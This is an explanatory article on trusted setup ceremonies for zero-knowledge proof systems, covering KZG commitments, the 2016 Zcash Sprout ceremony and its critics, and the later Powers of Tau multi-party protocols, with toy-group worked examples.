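# Trusted setup ceremonies and the one-honest-participant assumption

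## What does a trusted setup produce, and why is its secret dangerous?

A trusted setup is a one-time procedure that produces the public parameters of certain cryptographic proof systems. It starts from a secret random number, and anyone who still knows that number afterwards can forge proofs. Since 2016, many projects have therefore generated their parameters in ceremonies, in which several parties each contribute a secret of their own. If at least one party follows the rules and destroys their contribution, nobody can use the secret to forge proofs. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, lists close to 40 such projects, nearly all tied to blockchains, with between 5 and 141,416 contributions each. Some systems that rely on these parameters have billions of dollars at stake.

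### Proofs and circuits

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In *Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a server with a private genetic database. A client wants the output of a known function on that data and assurance that the server computed it correctly. The server is willing to share the output but not the data. If the server has already published a commitment to the database (a short value that fixes the data without revealing it), a zero-knowledge proof can convince the client that the output is correct without revealing anything else about the data.

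A trusted setup puts soundness at risk, the property that nobody can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. A SNARK, short for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", is a short, quickly checked proof of a computation, sent in a single message. It is called an argument because its soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) introduced a system that needs only three elements of a mathematical group per proof, however long the computation. Single-message proofs of this kind also need a reference string, a set of public parameters that the prover and verifier share.

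Before anyone can prove a statement with a SNARK, a programmer has to write it as a circuit, a list of equations in which one sum times another equals a third. For example, the statement "I know a number whose fourth power is 81" becomes the two equations x · x = u and u · u = 81, where x is the number and u is its square. An honest prover fills in x = 3 and u = 9.

Groth's system, like several before it, turns the list into one statement about polynomials. Let the first equation belong to the point X = 1 and the second to X = 2. The left-hand factors are 3 and 9, and the line through them is 6X − 3. The right-hand factors give the same line. The products are 9 and 81, on the line 72X − 63. Now subtract:

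(6X − 3)² − (72X − 63) = 36(X − 1)(X − 2)

The difference is divisible by (X − 1)(X − 2) exactly when both equations hold. A prover who tries x = 2 and u = 4 gets the lines 2X, 2X and 77X − 73, and the division leaves a remainder.

Checking whole polynomials would save the verifier little work, so the verifier tests the identity at a single point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the point is chosen at random from an enormous range and hidden from the prover, a false identity will almost certainly fail there. A prover who knows the point can easily cheat by finding polynomials that satisfy the identity at that point alone. The setup therefore has to fix a secret point, called tau, in a form that lets everyone use it without learning its value.

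### Hiding a number in an exponent

The setup hides its secret in a group, which here means a set of elements that are all powers of one element g, the generator. In a very small example, g = 2 and multiplication is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. The group therefore has eleven elements, and exponents count modulo 11.

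It is easy to compute an element from its exponent. The discrete logarithm problem is to find the exponent from the element, such as 5 from 9. In a group of eleven elements, anyone can look up the answer in the list. Ben-Sasson and colleagues use groups whose size is a number at least 250 bits long, or about 75 decimal digits, and the security of the setup depends on the assumption that nobody can find the exponent in groups that large.

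A structured reference string is a row of such elements,

g, g^tau, g^(tau²), g^(tau³), …

up to the highest power that the application needs. It is "structured" because each entry encodes a power of the same secret. In the small group with tau = 4, the first three entries are 2, 16 and 9 (4² is 16, which is 5 modulo 11, and 2⁵ is 9 modulo 23). Anyone holding the row can compute g^f(tau) for a polynomial f by raising the entries to f's coefficients and multiplying the results. No knowledge of tau goes into it.

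Some cryptographic systems use an unstructured string, which anyone can derive by hashing a public value, so nobody ever holds a secret. But Fuchsbauer notes in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* that there is no known way to create even the first three entries of a structured string without knowing tau, so somebody has to handle that secret, whole or in pieces. Wang and colleagues call the secret-free alternatives plainly superior for security. They say trusted setups are still used because they are efficient, since SNARKs with a structured string made for one circuit still have the smallest proofs and the fastest proving and checking.

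One more tool is necessary. From g^a and g^b anyone can compute g^(a+b), by multiplying, but not g^(ab). A pairing is a function e on certain groups that makes up for this in part:

e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab)

The result lies in a different group, so the trick works once and not repeatedly. Once is enough to test whether two hidden exponents multiply to a third. It also lets anybody test the string itself: if e(g^tau, g^tau) equals e(g^(tau²), g), the third entry really does encode the square of what the second encodes. (Practical systems mostly use pairings between two different groups, which changes the bookkeeping but not the idea.)

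### The KZG commitment

The most widely used tool built on such a string is the KZG commitment, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, who introduced it in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*. It lets someone commit to a whole polynomial with one short value and later prove what the polynomial equals at chosen points. Many SNARKs are built around it.

To commit to f, the prover publishes C = g^f(tau), a single group element. To prove that f(z) = y, the prover relies on a fact from school algebra: f(X) − y is divisible by X − z exactly when f(z) = y. So if the claim is true, the quotient

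q(X) = (f(X) − y) / (X − z)

is itself a polynomial. The prover computes it and sends g^q(tau) as the proof, again one group element. In terms of exponents, the proof is g^((f(tau) − y)/(tau − z)).

The verifier checks that e(C / g^y, g) equals e(proof, g^tau / g^z). All the ingredients are public. The tutorial *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* (2020) works this equation down to its exponents:

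f(tau) − y = q(tau) · (tau − z)

This is the divisibility test, carried out at the one point tau.

Suppose a prover wants to claim a wrong value y'. The exponent that would pass is still (f(tau) − y')/(tau − z), which is the sum of the honest quotient at tau and (f(z) − y')/(tau − z). The prover can use the string to compute g raised to the first term. The second term requires g^(1/(tau − z)), which the string doesn't help compute because its exponents are powers of tau, not fractions. Kate and colleagues base their security proof on the t-strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, which states that nobody who has only the string can efficiently produce a number c together with g^(1/(tau + c)). Anyone who could prove two different values at the same z could combine the two proofs into such a pair.

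A person who knows tau avoids this problem because they can compute tau − z as an ordinary number, divide by it, and raise g to the result.

### A forgery in a group of eleven elements

An example of the attack in the small group uses tau = 4, the polynomial f(X) = X + 1 and the point z = 2. The true value is f(2) = 3. The commitment is 2^f(4) = 2⁵, which is 9 modulo 23. A prover who does not know tau can compute this value by multiplying the string's entries 16 and 2.

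This group has no pairing, so this example runs the check directly on the exponents, which a real verifier never sees. For the honest claim y = 3, the quotient is (X + 1 − 3)/(X − 2) = 1. The left side of the check is 5 − 3 = 2 and the right side is 1 · (4 − 2) = 2, so the proof passes.

Now suppose the forger makes the false claim that y = 9. The left side becomes 5 − 9 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The forger knows that tau − z is 2, so they need a number that gives 7 modulo 11 when doubled. That number is 9, since 9 · 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The forged proof is 2⁹, or 6 modulo 23, and it passes the check.

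Nothing is special about the value 9. The forger can do the same for every value there is:

| Claimed value of f(2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (true) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the proof that passes | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| The proof itself | 3 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 8 |

Every claim, true or false, has exactly one proof that passes verification, even in a group of the size used in practice. The verifier is protected because nobody can find the passing proof for a false claim without knowing tau. If tau leaks, according to Wang and colleagues, the commitment no longer binds its maker, and soundness fails for every SNARK built on it.

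### Why a forged proof looks like a valid one

A KZG verifier checks one equation, and for each claim only one element satisfies it. A forger who knows tau can compute that element for a false claim, so the proof contains no sign of the forgery.

Zero-knowledge SNARKs add randomness to their proofs, but proofs forged with the setup secret have no statistical oddity that would expose them. This follows from the definition of zero knowledge. To show that a proof reveals nothing about the prover's private data, cryptographers describe a simulator, a procedure that lets anyone with only the setup secret make acceptable proofs. If nobody can tell the simulator's proofs from real ones, the real ones cannot reveal anything about the private data.

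In Groth's system, a proof consists of three values, A, B and C, and the secret consists of five numbers, one of which is the evaluation point. An honest prover's random choices make A and B uniformly random, and the simulator picks A and B at random. In both cases the verification equation then determines C, so the two kinds of proof have identical distributions, and no amount of data or computing power can distinguish them. The simulator doesn't rely on the statement being true, so given the secret and a false statement, it still produces a proof that the verifier accepts.

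So a better design could not remove the backdoor. Fuchsbauer describes the reference string of such systems as subvertible by design. He also reports a result with Bellare and Scafuro that no proof system for non-trivial statements can have zero knowledge and also stay sound when an attacker makes the string. Designers can only make sure that nobody ends up holding the secret.

Zcash, a cryptocurrency modelled on Bitcoin, can hide the amounts and the parties of a payment. The network accepts a hidden payment because a SNARK proves that it follows the rules, including that the payer is not spending coins that never existed. Anyone who can forge the SNARK can therefore create coins. *The Design of the Ceremony*, by the Electric Coin Company, which launched Zcash, compares this to an early Bitcoin bug that let someone counterfeit 184 billion coins. People noticed those coins because Bitcoin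 shows every amount. A forged hidden payment looks like any other on the ledger, and the company conceded that Zcash 1.0 would have no comparable way to detect counterfeiting. It planned to propose a public measure of the total money supply later.

### What the secret does not reveal

The Electric Coin Company's *How To Generate SNARK Parameters Securely* calls the secret "toxic waste" and states that someone who obtained it could counterfeit money but could not violate any user's privacy. They also could not steal other people's coins.

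The reason is easiest to see with a plain KZG commitment. Someone who knows tau learns from C at most one more point on the hidden polynomial, its value at tau, and even that value appears only in an exponent. Kate and colleagues observe that one extra point is not enough to determine the polynomial, as long as the prover has revealed fewer values than its degree.

It took longer to establish that privacy survives a corrupted setup for full SNARKs. The designers of Zerocash, the protocol behind Zcash, asserted that anonymity would survive but gave no argument. Fuchsbauer later argued that if the setup string passes certain consistency checks, proofs made from different private data have the same distribution, even when the string's maker was malicious and kept the secret. Old proofs therefore contain no private data that someone who later obtains tau could extract. Fuchsbauer proved this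 for five SNARK constructions or slight variants of them, but argued it only informally for Zcash as a whole.

Privacy can fail, however, if nobody checks that the parameters are well formed. Fuchsbauer recounts an attack by Campanelli, Gennaro, Goldfeder and Nizzardo on a scheme for selling information over Bitcoin, in this case the solution to a Sudoku puzzle. The buyer made the parameters, and the seller used them to prove that the solution was correct. By deliberately malforming the parameters, the buyer could learn something about the solution from the proof before paying. The SNARK software did not publish enough for a seller to check the parameters, and four additional group elements would have made the check possible. A leak of tau from well-formed parameters does not compromise privacy in this way.

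### What "honest" means in a ceremony

If a single trusted party runs the setup, security depends on that party generating the parameters correctly and leaking nothing else, as Ben-Sasson and colleagues explain. Their 2015 protocol, the first of its kind for SNARKs according to Pruden and Matlala, divides the job among several parties, whose secrets are multiplied together to form the final one. The protocol guarantees a sound result if at least one party is honest, which is the one-honest-participant assumption. Users don't need to know who the honest participant was, but they must separately assume that nobody can compute tau from the published string.

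"Honest" is a slightly misleading word here, because the condition concerns what happened to a number, not a participant's character. A well-meaning volunteer with a hacked laptop counts as dishonest. The condition has four parts, and the same participant must meet all of them.

The participant must choose the secret unpredictably. Suppose every other participant colludes, and the last one's random number generator could produce only a million outcomes. The colluders know all the other factors of tau, so they can multiply those factors by each of the million candidates, raise g to the result, and compare it with the published g^tau until one matches. Bottinelli (2020) points out in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*, written for the security firm NCC Group, that such a flaw would make the whole computation worthless even if every participant behaved honestly.

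The secret must not leak while it exists. It stays in a computer's memory while the participant's calculation runs, which can take hours in the larger ceremonies, and malware or a physical eavesdropper could copy it during that time without the participant knowing.

Afterwards the participant must erase their factor. But Bottinelli explains that programs normally leave a variable's contents in memory after they finish using it, and that compilers sometimes delete the instruction meant to overwrite those contents because nothing appears to use the result. Wang and colleagues note that once one participant's factor is gone, an attacker can't recover tau even by later corrupting that participant.

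Finally, the contribution has to be part of the final string. Bottinelli gives the example of a two-person ceremony. Alice picks a secret, computes her element from it and passes the element to Bob. Bob should build on it, but he discards it and publishes an element made from his own secret alone. He now knows the entire secret, even though Alice met the other three parts of the condition. Nobody could tell this from the output, because a random group element looks the same whichever way he made it. To prevent this, a ceremony needs a public record in which anyone can check that each new string was built on the one before.

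## How did six people set up Zcash in 2016?

Six people made Zcash's first parameters on 22 and 23 October 2016, after a day of final preparations. The currency launched on 28 October. They published a record that lets anyone check that each person built on the previous person's work. The parameters were for Sprout, Zcash's first shielded pool (the part of the currency that hides amounts and owners).

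Zooko Wilcox, the chief executive of the company behind Zcash, took part and chose the other five. Writing for the Electric Coin Company, he described them as people he trusted to be ethical and to practise good information security. He invented false names for three of them, so that anyone who eavesdropped on the group or subverted one member would not learn whom else to attack. They worked in this order:

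| Turn | Participant | Background | When the name came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Andrew Miller | Computer scientist and technical adviser to Zcash | At the start, within the group |
| 2 | Peter Van Valkenburgh | Research director at Coin Center, working from Washington | At the start, within the group |
| 3 | "John Dobbertin" | Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor | April 2022 |
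| 4 | Zooko Wilcox | Chief executive, working from a hotel in Boulder, Colorado | At the start, within the group |
| 5 | "Moses Spears" | Derek Hinch of the security firm NCC Group, in Austin | 23 October 2016 |
| 6 | "Fabrice Renault" | Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, driving across British Columbia | 27 October 2016 |

### Computers that never touched a network

Each participant used two computers. One, the compute node, held the secret and never connected to any network. Participants bought it new, ideally from a randomly chosen shop, and removed its wireless adapters and hard drive before switching it on. The other, the network node, exchanged messages with a coordinating server run by Sean Bowe, one of the engineers who wrote the software. Participants moved data between the two by burning a DVD on one and carrying it to the other.

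Malicious data on a disc might exploit a flaw in the DVD drive or in the program that read the disc. The designers therefore chose write-once discs, so that an intruder could not erase the traces. They also ran the disc-reading program under a security-hardened version of Linux. Bowe later explained on the discussion site Hacker News that he hoped this would force an attacker to find two flaws instead of one.

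Bowe and some of the participants rehearsed three times in the month before the ceremony. According to the official account (Bitzec, a Zcash offshoot, hosts a copy), a DVD drive broke in the first rehearsal and a network connection failed in the second. The third had nearly finished when another drive failed. On 21 October the team rebuilt the boot discs to include a fix for Dirty COW, a Linux vulnerability that had just become public.

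### Commitments first, then three stages

The protocol came from 2015 work by Ben-Sasson and colleagues. Bowe, Gabizon and Green adapted it and tried to simplify it in *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK* (2017). Zcash then used a slightly altered form of the Pinocchio proof system, whose parameters depend on eight secret numbers, including tau. Each participant picks a share of each secret, and the final secret is the product of its shares.

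Two participants can make one string without needing to know each other's numbers. In the small group used earlier (powers of 2 modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11), suppose the first participant picks 3 and publishes 2, 2³ and 2⁹, which are 2, 8 and 6. The second participant picks 5, keeps the first entry, raises the second entry to the 5th power and the third to the 25th, and gets 2, 16 and 9. This is the string for tau = 3 · 5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11.

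The second participant also publishes 2⁵, or 9, as a public key for his share. In a group with a pairing, anyone can then check that the same exponent turns 2 into 9 and 8 into 16. He adds a short proof that he knows this exponent, so he can't just copy or combine other people's public values.

All six participants had to choose their shares before anyone revealed a public key. Otherwise, the last participant could have looked at the other public keys, tried many shares of his own, and published whichever one gave the final string a property he wanted. Each compute node generated a share, using extra randomness that the participant typed in, and displayed a hash of the public key. The hash is a short fingerprint that fixes the key without revealing it. The participant copied it by hand to the network node. The participants revealed their keys only after the coordinator had recorded all six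 hashes.

Stage 1 produced the powers of tau. Each participant in turn received data from the coordinator, burned it to a disc and carried the disc to the compute node. The participant then wrote down the hash shown on the screen and waited more than half an hour for the computation. The result went back on a second disc. Each turn took about an hour.

The coordinator then combined the powers of tau into the values that Zcash's circuit required, which took over an hour on a server with 128 processor cores. This step needs no secrets, so anyone can repeat it. In stage 2, the participants multiplied more of their secrets into these values, which took each of them about two hours. In stage 3, they applied the last secrets to sums of the stage 2 results, so nobody could begin until everyone had finished stage 2. This took each of them about 40 minutes. Each participant then switched off their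 compute node, which should have erased their secrets because the machine had held them only in memory.

The ceremony lasted about 27 hours. Its transcript contains every message, and a public program can check the transcript and regenerate the same parameters from it. The organisers posted a chain of hashes of the messages to Twitter and the Internet Archive and time-stamped it in the Bitcoin blockchain.

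Participants could publish the hashes they had written down to help outsiders check that a coordinator had not invented a participant. Van Valkenburgh's *Oct 21-23 Run of ZCASH* lists hashes of his two boot discs, which match the official ones. His commitment differs from the official string by five repeated characters and one letter in the wrong case, which look like copying errors.

In a paper that appeared eight months after the ceremony, Bowe and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls all participants but one has only a negligible chance of forging a proof, under several standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. The theorem covers only what an attacker can do with the protocol's messages, so it does not rule out secrets leaking from a participant's computer or a flaw in the proof system itself. A Zcash cryptographer found such a flaw in 2018.

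### Why the protocol suited six people

Each participant's three turns took about 3 hours 40 minutes in total, and only one person could work at a time. At that pace, a thousand participants would have needed roughly 150 days. Because later stages reused the same secrets, each participant would have had to guard a running computer holding their secret until their last turn. Even with six people, Bowe recalled, a participant might wait around eight hours between turns.

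The participants also couldn't leave early, because they had fixed their shares at the start. If one dropped out, the others had to begin again. Ben-Sasson and colleagues had noted that a malicious party can stop such a protocol this way, although everyone can see who did it. If each participant has a 1% chance of dropping out, a group of six finishes about 94% of the time, while a group of a thousand finishes about once in 23,000 attempts. In the Zcash ceremony, the order of turns needed adjusting because some of the six had to finish early on the second day.

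The fixed list also created a security risk. An attacker who learned the six names would have known which machines to attack and would have had more than a day to do it. The organisers kept the date, the names and the software secret until the ceremony was over.

### A foil-lined box, a fire pit and a hidden examiner

Wilcox left each participant to add their own precautions, hoping that an attacker would need a different plan for every site. Todd's were the most elaborate, and he didn't tell Wilcox about them in advance. Bitcoin Institute's *Peter Todd's participation in the Zcash trusted setup ceremony* (2016) recounts that he bought his equipment with cash, booked dummy airline tickets and built a box of foil-lined cardboard to block radio signals from the compute node. He then drove north through the interior of British Columbia, running the computations on the way and uploading the last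 result from the visitor centre in Prince George. The next day he took the laptop apart and burned the components with a propane torch.

Todd told CoinDesk that he had a 50% to 90% chance of having avoided a compromise, and added that only one of the six participants had to succeed (*Zcash and the Art of Security Theater*, 2016). On Hacker News he admitted that his laptop model was vulnerable to an attack through Intel's management engine, a separate processor built into the machine.

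In Boulder, four security cameras monitored Wilcox's compute node while a film crew and the journalist Morgen Peck observed him. Afterwards the group went outside to a fire, where his sister-in-law smashed the chips with a hammer (Fortune, 2017).

Peck's IEEE Spectrum report, *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*, also describes how her phone began playing audio from the participants' video call on the first evening, although she had not joined it. Wilcox's voice came from the phone a fraction of a second after he spoke, as if it had travelled through a server. By the time she wrote the report, an examination of the phone had found no cause.

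Eran Tromer, one of the inventors of Zcash's protocol, had shown that the sound of a computer can reveal a secret key. He thought it extremely unlikely that an ordinary phone several feet away could have picked up anything useful. Even if it had, the attacker would have obtained only one of the six shares.

Hinch contributed a share like the others, but the Zcash company had also hired his firm, NCC Group, to attack the process. Of the Zcash team, only Wilcox and the chief technology officer, Nathan Wilcox, knew about this. Hinch ran an exact copy of the boot disc on a second machine, where he had administrator access, and tried to extract the secret from it. CoinDesk's *Zcash Audit Finds No Serious Issues in Launch Ceremony Security* reports that his remote attacks failed. A FireWire card, which can read memory directly, let him copy 2.2 of the machine's 8 gigabytes of memory, but the secret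 was not in that part. He had to fit the card before the ceremony started, and the machine that held the real share was on camera.

In Electric Coin Company's *Ceremony Audit Results* (2017), NCC Group gives its expert opinion that nobody compromised its own compute node. If that is right, the setup is safe whatever happened at the other five sites. But Electric Coin Company was paying NCC Group, which was assessing its own node. NCC Group also tested mainly for intruders, suspicious processes and network traffic, and a boot disc that generated predictable "random" numbers might not have shown any of these signs.

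### The critics and the organisers' replies

Todd was a sceptic before Wilcox invited him, and his published account of the road trip opened with objections. He wrote that he and the others could never prove to a third party that they had not colluded. Wilcox agreed that all six could have staged the whole event, including the videos, and that nobody can prove they kept no copy of a secret. Partly for this reason, he proposed that Zcash add a public measure of the money supply.

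Outsiders also had to trust the founder's judgement of the participants' character. Greg Slepak, who founded a security company and was an early critic of the setup, complained to CoinDesk that the other seven billion people on Earth had to trust these six. Three of the six had ties to the company: Wilcox ran it, Miller advised it and NCC Group worked for it. Wilcox replied that he had included Todd, a known critic, because taking part would give Todd the best view of any faults. Todd received his expenses but no fee. His participation makes a conspiracy of insiders less plausible, but only to people who trust him.

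Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, objected to the secrecy. He told Peck that if the cryptography worked as described, only the shares should have needed hiding. Wilcox answered that secrecy was an extra obstacle for attackers and that the real defence was the number of participants. But the secrecy also meant that independent experts could not examine the software until the ceremony was over. If they had then found a leak, the only remedy would have been a new set of parameters.

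The most damaging objection is that all six participants booted the same software disc, which one team had built. In a later talk, *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, Todd argued that the six stations therefore amounted to a single party. The disc contained hundreds of megabytes of precompiled Linux programs that nobody had taken apart. The team had compiled its own code with a version of the Rust compiler released only the day before, and nobody could say how that compiler had itself been built. Todd could not know what his compute node did inside its foil box, and the other participants could not know what theirs did either.

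Bowe pointed out in October 2017 that the code was public and that the team had made the discs reproducible, so anyone could rebuild them from source and compare the result. Any sabotage in the software could therefore be discovered later. Todd replied that this helps only if people rebuild the discs and inspect everything that goes into them, and that a year after the ceremony nobody had done so properly. Bowe agreed that more auditing was needed. In his talk, Todd added that the build script contained a broken link and specified the latest stable compiler instead of a fixed version, so a later rebuild would use a different compiler and could fail to match.

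How to read Todd's own estimate depends on this dispute. If each of the six stations independently had a 50% chance of staying clean, there was a 1 in 64 chance that all of them would fail. If a flaw on the shared disc exposed every secret, the number of stations would make no difference. No evidence of such a flaw has come to light, but the participants' separate precautions could not have protected against it.

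Another of Todd's criticisms has held up less well. He wrote that some experts thought breaking Zcash's elliptic curve would take only 2⁸⁰ operations, while others said 2⁹⁶. Bowe thought the lower figure was for a different curve in the same software library, one that Zcash did not use, and said later analysis put the number near 2¹¹⁰. Todd replied that experts would not be so confused about well-tested cryptography.

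Todd eventually withdrew his account. An archived copy from 10 October 2017 shows the text intact, and by 27 December grarpamp (2017), in *Zcash 2nd Ceremony Call for Review / Participation*, was directing readers to that copy as the version without strikethrough. In the replacement note, quoted in Digital Money Box's *Famed Whistleblower Edward Snowden Reveals He Took Part in the Zcash Launch Ceremony*, Todd gave unanswered questions about the builds as his reason and added that he no longer thought the setup deserved the name "multi-party computation". He does not seem to have doubted his description of events. On 27 December, in the same mailing-list discussion, he asked a critic what exactly was incorrect in it (Todd, 2017).

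CoinDesk and later Todd used the label "security theater", which means measures that mainly make people feel safer. The label fits the burning better than it fits the protocol. Destroying a memory chip guards against someone recovering data from it, but a film of the destruction cannot show that nobody copied the secret first. The public transcript, by contrast, lets a stranger verify the computation without trusting anyone's account of it.

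Wilcox spoke of a "half-life of doubt" and said that only years of growing value without a hack would satisfy him. Such a record would be weak evidence, because forged Zcash payments look like real ones and a patient counterfeiter could sell a few coins at a time. Slepak thought that intelligence agencies had the strongest motive to attack. Steve Ehrlich, a former senior intelligence analyst, doubted that they would bother with a currency then worth $3.2 million in total. But an attacker had to steal the shares that weekend, before knowing what Zcash would be worth. By Todd's figures, its value later peaked at $2–3 billion.

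### What did an unknown participant add?

For more than five years, outsiders knew the third participant only as John Dobbertin. In April 2022, Edward Snowden said in a video that he had used the name (Locke, 2022, *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man*). He said he had joined because academic cryptographers he trusted were working on Zcash and because he believes free trade requires private trade.

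The false name was useful during the ceremony, mainly until Snowden switched off his computer. He had revealed secrets of the US National Security Agency, so intelligence services had strong reason to watch him, and an attacker who knew he was involved would have had an obvious first target.

Before 2022, Dobbertin's participation gave a sceptical outsider little extra assurance. The transcript shows that a third participant contributed, but not that this was a separate person, since Wilcox could have operated both stations. A cautious reader would have counted only the other five participants. This was safe under the one-honest-participant assumption, because an extra dishonest share does not weaken an honest one.

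The disclosure helped that reader judge how likely Dobbertin was to collude. Snowden was an unlikely partner in any plot by US agencies, since the US had charged him with espionage and he was living in Russia, although his living there might worry someone more concerned about Moscow. The disclosure also came years later from the participants' side, and the official list of outside reports has entries from Miller, Van Valkenburgh and Todd but none from Dobbertin. Snowden could have proved his role mathematically by showing that he knew Dobbertin's share, but only if he had failed to erase it.

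## How can anyone add to a setup without trusting earlier participants?

In *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model* (2017), Sean Bowe, Ariel Gabizon and Ian Miers published a protocol that removed most of the constraints of Zcash's first ceremony. A participant can join at any time, do one computation and leave, so the organisers don't need a list of names at the start and nobody has to guard a secret between turns. In Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, Bowe wrote that the number of participants was now practically unbounded. Nearly all the ceremonies that Wang and colleagues list use some version of this protocol.

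### One computation per participant

The first half of the protocol, Powers of Tau, starts from a string that hides no secret. In the small group used earlier (powers of 2 modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11), this is 2, 2, 2, the string for tau = 1. A participant picks a secret s, leaves the first entry alone, raises the second to the power s and raises the third to the power s². In a longer string, the entry for the i-th power of tau is raised to s^i. Three participants might proceed like this:

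| Secret added | String afterwards | tau |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 8, 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 2, 16, 9 | 3 · 5 = 15, or 4 |
| 7 | 2, 18, 8 | 4 · 7 = 28, or 6 |

Sprout's participants did the same arithmetic, but here each participant needs only the latest string. The person with the secret 7 could join a month after the others without knowing who they were or whether any of them was honest.

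### How to recognise a replaced string

Suppose the last of the three participants cheats by discarding 2, 16, 9 and making a new string from the secret 6. He gets 2, 18, 8, the same string an honest participant with the secret 7 would have published, but he knows that tau is 6.

Public keys like those in Sprout expose him. The honest participant's key is 2⁷, or 13, and the pairing check compares it with the second entries of the old and new strings, 16 and 18:

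e(18, 2) = e(16, 13)

In exponents this is 6 · 1 = 4 · 7, which holds modulo 11. To pass, the cheat also needs the key 13, which he would have to compute as 2^(6/4) without knowing the 4. In a large group, the old string gives him g^tau, g^(tau²) and so on, but not the g^(1/tau) he needs.

Participants must also prove that they know the exponent behind their key. A hash function maps the key to a group element, say 3, whose exponent nobody knows. The honest participant raises 3 to the 7th power and publishes the result, 2. The check e(2, 2) = e(3, 13) confirms that this exponent is the one in the key. A different key hashes to a different element, so nobody can reuse an earlier participant's proof for their own key.

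A verifier then tests whether the string is a proper row of powers, here by checking that e(8, 2) = e(18, 18). The verifier also checks that the second entry is not 1. Someone who picked 0 as their secret would turn the string into 2, 1, 1 and pass all the other checks, and everybody would know that tau was 0.

Real strings can have millions of entries, and pairings are slow to compute. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, describes a shortcut in *How do trusted setups work?* (2022). The verifier raises each entry to a random power and multiplies the results together, then does the same with the entries shifted by one place. A single pairing check shows whether the two totals match. A wrong entry makes the check fail unless the random powers happen to cancel the error, which is negligibly likely in a group of realistic size.

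### Why one unknown factor is enough

In the earlier example, with the string 2, 16, 9, a dishonest participant who contributed the 5 would know that tau is 5 times the other secret. That secret could be any number from 1 to 10, and the ten products modulo 11 are 5, 10, 4, 9, 3, 8, 2, 7, 1 and 6. Every possible tau appears exactly once, so knowing only the 5 doesn't rule out any value of tau, and neither does knowing only the 3.

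The published string determines tau, but in a large group she would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find it. Knowing her own share, 5, doesn't help, since anyone who found tau could divide it by 5 and get the other person's secret as well.

Forging a proof might still be easier than finding tau, so a security argument has to cover forgery too. For KZG commitments the argument is short. Say that everyone except one participant colludes. The colluders know k, the product of their own secrets, and tau = k · h, where h is the honest secret. Anyone who can prove two different values at the same point can compute a number c together with g^(1/(tau + c)), as the first section explained. The colluders raise that element to the power k:

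(g^(1/(kh + c)))^k = g^(1/(h + c/k))

This solves the same problem for h. So if they could forge with the ceremony's string, they could also break a string that one perfectly trusted person had made from h alone. They would add their own secrets to it, forge, and convert the result. The usual security assumption for KZG is that nobody can do this.

The argument works only if the colluders know k, so each contribution comes with a proof of knowledge. Bowe, Gabizon and Miers had shown that an attacker working alone can't produce such a proof without knowing the secret. But in *Snarky Ceremonies* (2021), Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues pointed out that a real attacker also sees other people's proofs and all the intermediate strings. They proved that a slightly modified proof of knowledge withstands this stronger attacker. They also found that one of the original precautions, including the whole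 public record so far in the hash, is unnecessary.

### Phase 1 and phase 2

Powers of tau are enough for KZG commitments, but Groth's 2016 system needs more. Its string also contains elements that combine powers of tau according to the equations of one particular circuit, divided by a second secret, delta. Roughly speaking, a prover has to build part of the proof from these combinations and can't make others without knowing delta, so the prover has to follow the circuit's equations.

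Bowe, Gabizon and Miers therefore split the setup into phases. Phase 1 is Powers of Tau. For Groth's system, it also includes rows for two more secrets, alpha and beta, which participants update in the same way. Once phase 1 is over, anyone can compute a circuit's combinations from the finished string. For example, with the polynomial X² + 3X + 1 and the string 2, 16, 9, the element 2^(tau² + 3·tau + 1) is the product of 9, 16³ and 2, which is 13.

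In phase 2, participants take turns again and apply new secrets to that element. A secret of 2 would turn 13 into 8, and a secret of 7 would then turn 8 into 12. In Groth's system, participants divide by their secrets instead of multiplying, but the principle is the same.

Participants must finish contributing to tau before its powers are combined. To multiply tau by a new secret s afterwards, someone would have to turn g^(tau² + 3·tau + 1) into g^(s²·tau² + 3·s·tau + 1). They can't do this by raising the element to a power, because that multiplies every term in the exponent by the same number. They would have to go back to the separate powers, update those and start phase 2 again.

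Every circuit, and every corrected version of a circuit, needs its own phase 2. PSE, an Ethereum Foundation team that builds cryptographic tools, ran phase 2 for an application with 16 circuits. According to PSE's *Zkopru Trusted Setup Completed* (2021), 369 people made more than 5,100 contributions in 22 days. The work per person depends on the size of the circuits. Wang and colleagues report that each contribution to the setup for Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of payments, took three seconds, and that the setup received 1,114 contributions. The setup for DeGate, an exchange, required 14 hours and 370 gigabytes per contribution and received five contributions.

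Phase 2 needs its own honest participant. If nobody contributed to it, delta would keep its public starting value of 1, no matter how many honest people had taken part in phase 1.

### Strings that stay open

*Updatable and Universal Common Reference Strings with Applications to zk-SNARKs* (Groth, Kohlweiss and colleagues, 2018) aims to avoid a new ceremony for each circuit. A reference string is updatable if anyone can add a publicly checkable contribution at any time, and soundness holds as long as at least one contributor so far was honest. It is universal if it works for every circuit up to some maximum size.

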